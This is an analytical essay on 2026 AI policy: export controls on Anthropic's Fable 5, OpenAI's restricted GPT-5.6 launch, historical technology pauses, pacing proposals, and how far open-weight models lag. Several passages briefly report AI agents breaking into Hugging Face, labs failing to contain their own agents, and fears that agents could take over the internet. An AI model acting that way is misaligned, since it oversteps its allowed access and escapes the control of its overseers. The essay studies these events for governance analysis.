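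Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company had tested, including several of its own weaker models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. If the report is right, though, anything the order took away from foreign attackers was available from a Chinese company the same day.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Officials withdrew the licence requirement once Anthropic accepted several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help them, and computing power for their research. It had also trained a new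 classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. The Information quoted a memo in which Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies got the model on 26 June. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the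 government would approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

After more testing and meetings with officials, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model publicly two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. Formally, OpenAI had agreed to a voluntary request while Anthropic had obeyed a binding order, but the delays were similar. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched to everyone on 26 June, the request delayed the full release by 13 days, while Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days. Under the June executive order, the administration was due to have a regular process for testing models' cyber capabilities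 by August.

### Did customers turn to open models?

Press reports soon linked the restrictions to greater use of open models. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted Haitham Mengad, co-founder of an AI music company, who called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers need not worry that a government will cut off its supplier. The Hindustan Times reported that Fable 5's absence had led many companies to examine their dependence on individual laboratories and experiment with open-weight models.

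Dawn also reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. An order issued on the evening of 12 June could have affected only the last 18 days or so of that period.

Most of the fall seems to have come before the order. CodeSOTA's *Agentic · Market trends* (2026), a snapshot taken two months earlier, on 14 April, put Google at about 13%, Anthropic at about 12% and OpenAI at about 10%. That adds up to about 35%, so about 20 of the 22 percentage points had already gone. CodeSOTA is a small tracking site and may measure use differently from the figures in Dawn, so the two points left to explain are only a rough estimate.

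Other counts also put the shift before June. Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of OpenRouter's traffic every week since 8 February, compared with an average of 11% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, a French business site's analysis of OpenRouter's data, found that Chinese models overtook American ones for good around 19 March. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models led for the twentieth week in a row in the second week of September, so the run began in late April.

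The main evidence for a larger effect is the change in usage in June. The Hindustan Times reported that customers used the leading American and Chinese laboratories' models about equally in May, but that in June use of the American models rose by two-thirds while use of the Chinese ones tripled. The American share of their combined use therefore fell from about half to 36%. The order may have contributed, but customers had other reasons to switch. DeepSeek's V4 models, released in the spring, had made the company the most used on OpenRouter by June. Another Chinese company, Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, and it came close to the leading American models on several tests.

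Price probably mattered more than the order. OpenRouter employee Justin Summerville said that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90% less, and the startup Lindy saved millions by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. On Vercel's similar service for software developers, the change came before any restriction. DeepSeek's share of tokens, the fragments of text by which companies measure use, rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index June 2026* (2026). DeepSeek still received only about 1% of customers' spending.

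There was also little existing use for the order to displace. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, GPT-5.6 had not been on sale at all, and customers could keep using Anthropic's older models. Even in June, use of American models on OpenRouter grew. The whole market probably shifted less than OpenRouter, which exists to let customers choose between models and so makes switching unusually easy. JDN points out that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead.

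Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models were still ahead in the week ending 22 November, almost five months after Fable 5 came back. This could be because they were cheaper, or because customers no longer trusted American suppliers. A better test would follow the Italian studies and compare companies that had used Fable 5 with similar companies that had not, before and after 12 June.

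R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes the strongest claim for displacement, arguing that restricting American models merely sends users elsewhere and that the order helped Chinese developers of open-weight models. The first claim is plausible for some customers, but the second needs more evidence, at least as a claim about development. Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, since it published the model a day later. New customers could help pay for its successor, but not for much of it if they spend as little as DeepSeek's customers do on Vercel.

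### Delaying a release or changing what gets built

The Italian and American cases support the view that regulation mostly delays release. In each, the company had already built the model when the government stepped in, and the public regained access, or got it for the first time, within about a month. The European launches took longer but followed the same pattern. Nothing in these cases suggests that a restriction delayed the next generation of models for nearly as long as it held up release.

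GDPR supports the view that regulation changes what people build. Developers abandoned some apps and never started others, and the apps they did make collected less data. Release dates don't capture this effect, because apps that were never made don't have them. Fable 5 also changed, returning with a stricter classifier, and Anthropic agreed to give the government more access to later models before release. A company that expects the government to test its next model has a reason to design it to pass.

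Much of the difference comes from how much warning companies had. App developers had two years between the passage of GDPR and the day it took effect, so they could plan their products around it. Anthropic had no notice, so the order could affect only the safeguards around a finished model. A permanent testing requirement would be more like GDPR, because companies would know about it before they began training. It would probably change how they build models more than how many they build, since a frontier model brings in much more revenue than a test costs. The staff and computing power that Anthropic promised for government testing leave less for other research, but the company has not said how much it will give.

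Outsiders have little time to offset a delay of two or three weeks. A safeguard lasts longer, but it restricts only the people who use the model it protects. R Street reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove its safety controls. Anyone who finds Fable 5's new classifier too strict, for good reasons or bad ones, can use a model like GLM-5.2 instead.

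## Has deliberation ever delayed a technology whose methods were public?

Deliberation needs no authority over anyone, so it could slow people whom boards and laws don't cover, if they agree to wait. Biologists agreed to wait in 1974, even though the technique had already been published. Other attempts to hold back published methods were less successful. Much of the difference seems to come from how many people could do the work, what equipment they needed, who paid them, and whether anyone would notice a violation.

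| Case | Who could do the work | Equipment | Who paid | Would anyone notice a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small community of molecular biologists | An ordinary laboratory and some scarce enzymes | Mostly public research agencies | Probably, since researchers wanted to publish |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | A few specialised groups | A high-containment laboratory | Mostly governments | Yes for American grant holders, less so elsewhere |
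| Encryption exports, 1990s | Any competent programmer | A home computer | Employers, or nobody | Rarely, once code was online |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Many machine learning graduates | About $50,000 of rented computing | Companies, or donors of computing time | Only if the person published the result |

### Biologists who agreed to wait

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria toxins or resistance to antibiotics that they did not naturally have. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria that might escape and infect people. The letter had no legal force, but biologists almost everywhere seem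 to have respected it.

The following February, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for riskier work, and to keep deferring a few. The original pause had lasted about seven months. Some work waited longer because it required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which nobody had yet bred. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned the recommendations into conditions for its grants.

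That summer, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended extra safeguards but not a ban, and the council agreed in February 1977, after another seven months' delay. The halt did not apply in neighbouring Boston.

Commercial competition soon strained the system. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified as safe for the purpose. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work, and the public learned of the breach only months later. NIH's rules did not bind Genentech, which was privately funded. Its partners built the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells, which avoided the strictest precautions. Their rivals at Harvard had to borrow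 a maximum-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site. Genentech succeeded first and announced human insulin from bacteria in September 1978.

The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted much longer but stopped less. This research gives a virus new abilities, and the pause covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread through the air between mammals. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing proposals. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten.

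NIH also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 it concluded that work on bat coronaviruses under an American grant, partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, fell outside the pause, and it let the grant continue. Critics still dispute that judgement. A foreign laboratory with its own funding could ignore the pause, and two research groups had already published their work on making bird flu spread between ferrets, in 2012.

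Both pauses were easier to keep because most biologists depended on a few public funders. A researcher who broke either pause risked losing a grant and might have had trouble publishing the results.

### Encryption on paper

The US government had much less control over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea behind modern public-key encryption in 1976, and by the 1990s a competent programmer could implement it at home. American law still classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it, and most exported products were limited to keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message in eight days by trying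 keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

By then strong encryption had already left the country. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. The rules covered software but not printed books, so in 1997 his company published the source code of a new version on paper. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program. Meanwhile, American courts were considering whether source code counted as speech under the Constitution, and several judges said it did. The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000.

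Export controls still slowed the spread of strong encryption. Netscape and Microsoft spent years giving most foreign customers browsers with weak keys, and people used what came with the program. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which attackers could exploit. In the 1990s experts and criminals could get strong encryption free, while ordinary users went without it. A rule that bound large AI companies but not people with downloaded weights might well have the same effect, which would restrict the wrong people if the concern is skilled attackers.

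Fine-tuning a published model resembles encryption on all four features. Pretraining a frontier model is more like gain-of-function research, except that investors pay for most of it and expect a return, so no single public agency can stop the work by withdrawing a grant.

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI tried to delay the release of an AI model whose method it had published. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on about eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI described the method in a paper but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. At first it released only a version with about a twelfth of the weights.

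Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. OpenAI used the interval to look for misuse and to let outside researchers study the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The May version, with 355 million weights, scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version, with 774 million, scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. Delaying the full model after August therefore withheld only a small improvement in credibility. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone.

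Other people had started rebuilding the model well before November. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had made a copy and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and the next year helped found the open research collective EleutherAI. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own model of the same size. They had collected similar web pages, adapted code from another research group's published model, and used about $50,000 worth of computing that Google provided free. Their model did about as well as OpenAI's on several standard tests. They argued that someone with worse intentions could do the same.

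The delay therefore lasted 189 days for anyone content with a close copy. Leahy's decision shows that persuasion can work on an independent developer, but it had to work on everyone capable of making a copy, and it failed with the next two people.

The delay gave OpenAI time for the Cornell study and the detector, and set an example of staged release that other developers discussed and sometimes followed. It is doubtful that the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and no wave of machine-written propaganda followed the full release, so the model was probably less dangerous than the company had feared. Research did not slow down either. In August 2019 Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large as GPT-2, and in May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2.

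Reproducing a model of a given strength also gets cheaper over time. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model the size of GPT-2 in a day for $672. The cost of reproducing a 2026 frontier model will fall too, though it starts much higher.

### From a pause to pacing

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to write shared safety rules in the meantime. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

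No leading laboratory announced such a pause. Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, unveiled his own AI company in July. Governments began to take more interest in AI, and the United Kingdom held an international summit on AI safety that November, but the letter was only one of several possible reasons.

The letter made no exception for open developers, but it hardly affected them at the time because none had a model close to GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1, probably the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 broadly, came out in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4 and long after a six-month pause would have ended. The appeal failed because the leading companies did not stop, and developers outside them had little to do with the failure.

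Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that 2023 was the wrong time for a pause anyway. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from more time with them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but the signatories also wanted time for rules and institutions, which governments could have begun to build without more capable models.

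The next major appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from 1,200 employees of AI companies in July 2026. It asked for the means to slow the field, a more modest request than an immediate halt. The signatories could put pressure on their employers, but not on Moonshot AI or a volunteer with a downloaded model.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei took up the employees' phrase in September. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He came to support it because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce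 the danger.

Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has since let in. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he wanted the US government to exempt them from antitrust law so they could legally discuss this. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Amodei suggested a speed limit on self-improving AI, modelled on the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. He thought such a limit was barely possible.

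The essay of 30 November turned part of this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government or licensed private testers would examine the model, and the government could block its training as well as its release. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this close to a licence to train. Amodei previously considered limiting the computing power companies use for research. He now prefers to stop any model that crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, because this gives companies a reason to make safer technology (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

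The proposed 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps improve later ones would apply only if the new model were significantly more capable. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei does not think AI can yet build successive generations without people, but that it could do so soon.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's experimental wait of 14 days hopelessly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, six more generations of Claude after AI starts to build its own successors. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days. Under Amodei's proposed law they would total 12 to 18 months, near the lower end of the year or two he asked for in September. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, since researchers could keep using the previous model. Tech Trenches points out that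 under the voluntary version Anthropic itself decides which research is about capabilities and which is about safety.

Amodei's proposed legal framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, so it would not cover hobbyists. An American company that published the weights of a frontier model would have to meet the same tests as Anthropic and wait as long. In July, Amodei's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he also wanted mandatory safety testing for all models, open and closed, before release, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

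An American law could not require Chinese developers to wait, so Amodei relies on restricting what they can obtain. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Export controls also can't preserve the waiting period once any developer publishes a model's weights, because everyone who downloads them can use the model for AI research the same day.

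### Altman and Brockman's ceiling

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would look mainly at whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

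They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were always guessing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its model much more useful without approaching the limit.

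Altman and Brockman want every frontier laboratory to accept the same commitment, but they give governments no specific role. They also don't say where the first limit lies, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

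They do not mention open models. Testers could measure perplexity most easily on an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can read its probabilities. But if they found after publication that the model was over the limit, nobody could withdraw it.

### The case for going faster

Altman, Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay within hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented, according to Parekh. Huang had said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that people who want to develop it safely should do so in the open. He has also argued that frightening talk about AI discourages the investment that would make it safer. On this view, wider access lets more people look for faults, and progress fixes them.

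Huang has an obvious interest in rapid growth because Nvidia sells the chips, but his argument deserves an answer. More capable models help safety research. Amodei agrees, and he exempts safety research from his waiting period. They disagree about what happens when safety research and capabilities speed up together. Amodei thinks capabilities are advancing faster, and the incidents of 2026 give him some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic failed to contain their own agents despite having a great deal of money.

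People also die when a lifesaving technology is delayed. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. As a rough calculation, suppose that AI will eventually prevent half of the world's approximately 60 million annual deaths, and that a slowdown postpones this by one year, so 30 million more people die. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, the slowdown saves more lives than it loses when it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than 30 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points. By this calculation, someone who thinks the danger is smaller than that, or that an extra year would not reduce it, should prefer to go faster.

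Diffie, whose work on encryption spread despite government controls, doubts that anyone can set the speed of AI development. He told Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, that people who think they can are "just deluding themselves". Encryption is good evidence for his view, but its methods needed only a home computer. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, gave Das the more common reason, that China might go ahead if the United States stopped.

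Amodei accepts a version of Desai's argument. He calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States has room to slow down while it restricts China's access to chips. Zvi agrees about slowing down and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included every relevant country would have his support. Häggström wants AI development to stop. He compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who cannot make the drive safe just by slowing down.

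## How far behind are open models, and who makes and oversees them?

When a board, a law or an agreement delays the leading companies, developers outside it still need time to build and publish an equally capable model. The lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. Estimates range from about three months to a year, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers measured the lag.

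The earliest estimate in the table is Epoch AI's from 2024, which Time reported. Epoch AI has since published two more general estimates, and its *Open-weight models* lists newer results for particular skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives an estimate for hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

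| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, reported by Time | Benchmark scores and training compute of models since 2018 | About a year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | A general index of capability, 2023–25 | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The same index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 months |
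| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch changed its method between the first two rows, so the difference between them doesn't show that open developers gained nine months on the leaders in about a year. The 2024 report put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B about 16 months behind, counting from GPT-4. Epoch then began combining many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, the same Llama model was level with the best closed model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The two rows also cover overlapping periods, because the three-month figure is an average that includes 2023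 and 2024, when the earlier report had found a lag of about a year.

The rise from three months to four is also weak evidence of a trend. The 90% confidence interval for the 2025 estimate runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch changed the calculation again. In 2025 it measured how long open models took to reach each level of capability. In 2026 it measured, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, how long ago the best closed models had pulled clearly ahead of the best open model available that day. That lag grows by a day for each day without a better open model.

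Both calculations count a statistical tie as catching up. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, its average lag for 2026 rose from four months to six. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, which beat GPT-5's 150.0 but not the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Under this rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

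The choice of test matters just as much. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, AISI found that GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it used few such simulations. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it was bad at hacking or bad at sticking to a long plan.

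Epoch suspects that its estimate of the gap is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. AISI's estimate may be slightly too high, since its staff did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

In 2025 AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so its newer figure of 4 to 7 months suggests that open developers were catching up. But AISI warned that they might not match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, released GLM-5.3 in August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*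 (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were closing in on American ones. Two months later, Epoch put the lag at 6 to 7 months, a less dramatic finding than Axios'.

Open models can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable if closed models have just improved. yaroslavvb points out that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as a GPT-5.4 model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. All these estimates measure the age of the closed models that open developers have matched, and nobody will know how long matching Fable 5 takes until open developers do it.

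The estimates also measure the lag from a model's public release, although companies finish their models earlier. By Amodei's account, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. If an open-weight model matched it in October, the lag would be four months from its release but eight from February. A delayed release therefore makes open developers seem closer even if they are working no faster, so the estimates are a poor guide to whether the delays of 2026 helped them catch up.

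Epoch's seven-month figure for China compares Chinese models with American ones, whether or not their developers publish the weights. It is an average since 2023, and for part of that time Meta made the strongest open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 on Epoch's index, while Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released the month before, scored 125.5. Counting only Chinese models therefore makes open models' lag look longer in those years. This effect should be much smaller in 2026, when the best open-weight models are Chinese.

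A capability that a closed model already has will probably stay closed for four to seven months. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead, or a fifth of a seven-month one.

### The companies behind open models

Companies train nearly all the leading open-weight models. The Chinese ones include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi. Mistral is French. In the United States, Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, and OpenAI and Google have published models smaller than the ones they sell. A company that publishes one model can withhold the next. Meta led the field with Llama but did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026.

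Volunteers are missing from this list because pretraining takes so much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. A home graphics card that sustained 100 trillion of these a second would need about 3,000 years. People have pooled computers over the internet to train smaller models, but none of the leading open-weight models was trained that way. Some American companies have used much more computing power than DeepSeek. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is nearly seven times as high.

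Some non-profits and universities pretrain models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. Its OLMo 2 13B took about a twentieth as much computing to train as DeepSeek V4-Pro. Smith, Patel and colleagues note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) that such projects get less attention and use than large corporate models. They mention an exception, Boltz-1, a fully open biology model from MIT that matched the state of the art. A university can therefore lead where a small model is enough, which matters if the worry is a particular dangerous skill rather than general ability.

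### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The Hindustan Times described it as only slightly less capable than Fable or OpenAI's Sol. In Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable and $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model.

Moonshot first sold access to K3 and promised to publish the weights later that month. Until then, it had the same control over K3 as Anthropic had over Fable, and could have looked for dangerous capabilities and withdrawn the model if it found any. AISI could not test K3 in the same way as other open models until Moonshot published the weights.

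Few home computers can run K3, even though its weights are public. An Nvidia H100, a common datacentre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 25 of them just to hold K3's two terabytes of weights. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the owner would need four servers. At $3 an hour for each chip, renting all 32 would cost $96 an hour.

Storing each weight in half a byte instead of a whole one would cut this to two servers, usually with some loss of quality. The model would still be far too large for a gaming card with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model, although some methods need less because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on.

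Most K3 users therefore probably rely on a company that hosts it. Hosts compete on price, so the original developer soon loses control of who uses its model. When the Hindustan Times compared prices for DeepSeek's V4 Flash, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens and the cheapest other host charged $0.18.

People who want to run models at home without relying on a company have to wait longer for the most capable ones, which reach hosting companies first. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

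### What communities do with the models

Volunteers fine-tune models, write tools to run and test them, compress them to fit on cheaper hardware, and share copies. Lee and colleagues counted more than 61,000 people who had commented on the r/LocalLLaMA forum in under two years, but few took part often. In the discussions the researchers sampled, at least half of the participants had left only one comment.

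Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a spring 2026 Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, 2.6 times the total for Meta. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%.

These counts show which models people build on, but they are a poor measure of how much anyone advances AI. A derivative may be a serious attempt to add a new skill or a compressed copy made in an afternoon. Automated systems can also download the same model repeatedly. Earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite found that a handful of developers make the models on Hugging Face, and that users switch as soon as a better one appears. A community that has spent months adapting one Qwen model often starts again when Alibaba publishes the next.

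Still, 150,000 derivatives are too many for any board or regulator to review one by one, and some of the people who make them have good reasons to avoid review. Members of r/LocalLLaMA valued privacy and wanted a model on their own machine that no company could change or withdraw. Some also wanted to escape what they saw as censorship by closed-model developers.

### Who can stop a release

Open projects have charters, licences and release policies of their own. They have occasionally delayed a model or made it harder to find, but there is little evidence that they have kept a capability from becoming publicly available.

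In 2021 EleutherAI, the collective that Connor Leahy helped found, explained why it would publish models larger than GPT-2. It said that safety researchers outside the big companies needed models to study, and that OpenAI had already shown a model like GPT-3 was possible. It had considered the risks and concluded that publication would add little to them. EleutherAI released GPT-J, with six billion weights, that year and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022.

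In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher revealed that he had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from 4chan's notoriously racist politics board and let it post there. Hugging Face blocked downloads of his model within days, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models of real people in 2025 after pressure from payment companies, but users copied thousands of them to Hugging Face. Platforms can make a model harder to find, which probably stops some casual misuse, but they can't delete the copies people already have.

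BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, made the most ambitious attempt at self-government. In 2022 the researchers published BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. They also wrote an ethical charter and a licence that forbids uses such as spreading false information to harm others or predicting who will commit a crime. Anyone who distributes a modified version must pass on the same restrictions.

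A licence can deter a company that worries about lawsuits, but a person who breaks it at home is hard to catch. There seems to be no public case of anyone enforcing BLOOM's licence. BigScience depended on a French public supercomputer, so its funders could have stopped the training by refusing computing time, much as a grant agency can stop a biologist's research by refusing funding.

Few leading developers have copied BLOOM's licence. The Manhattan Institute reports that among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases and 29% of American ones carry the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. Neither licence restricts how people may use the model.

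Z.ai also chose the MIT licence for GLM-5.3, but it held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners helped evaluate the model before Z.ai published the weights. This shows that an open-weight developer can slow itself down for safety, and the delay may have given the partners time to find and fix some flaws. The restriction ended completely when the weights came out, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require registration for the models that are best at hacking.

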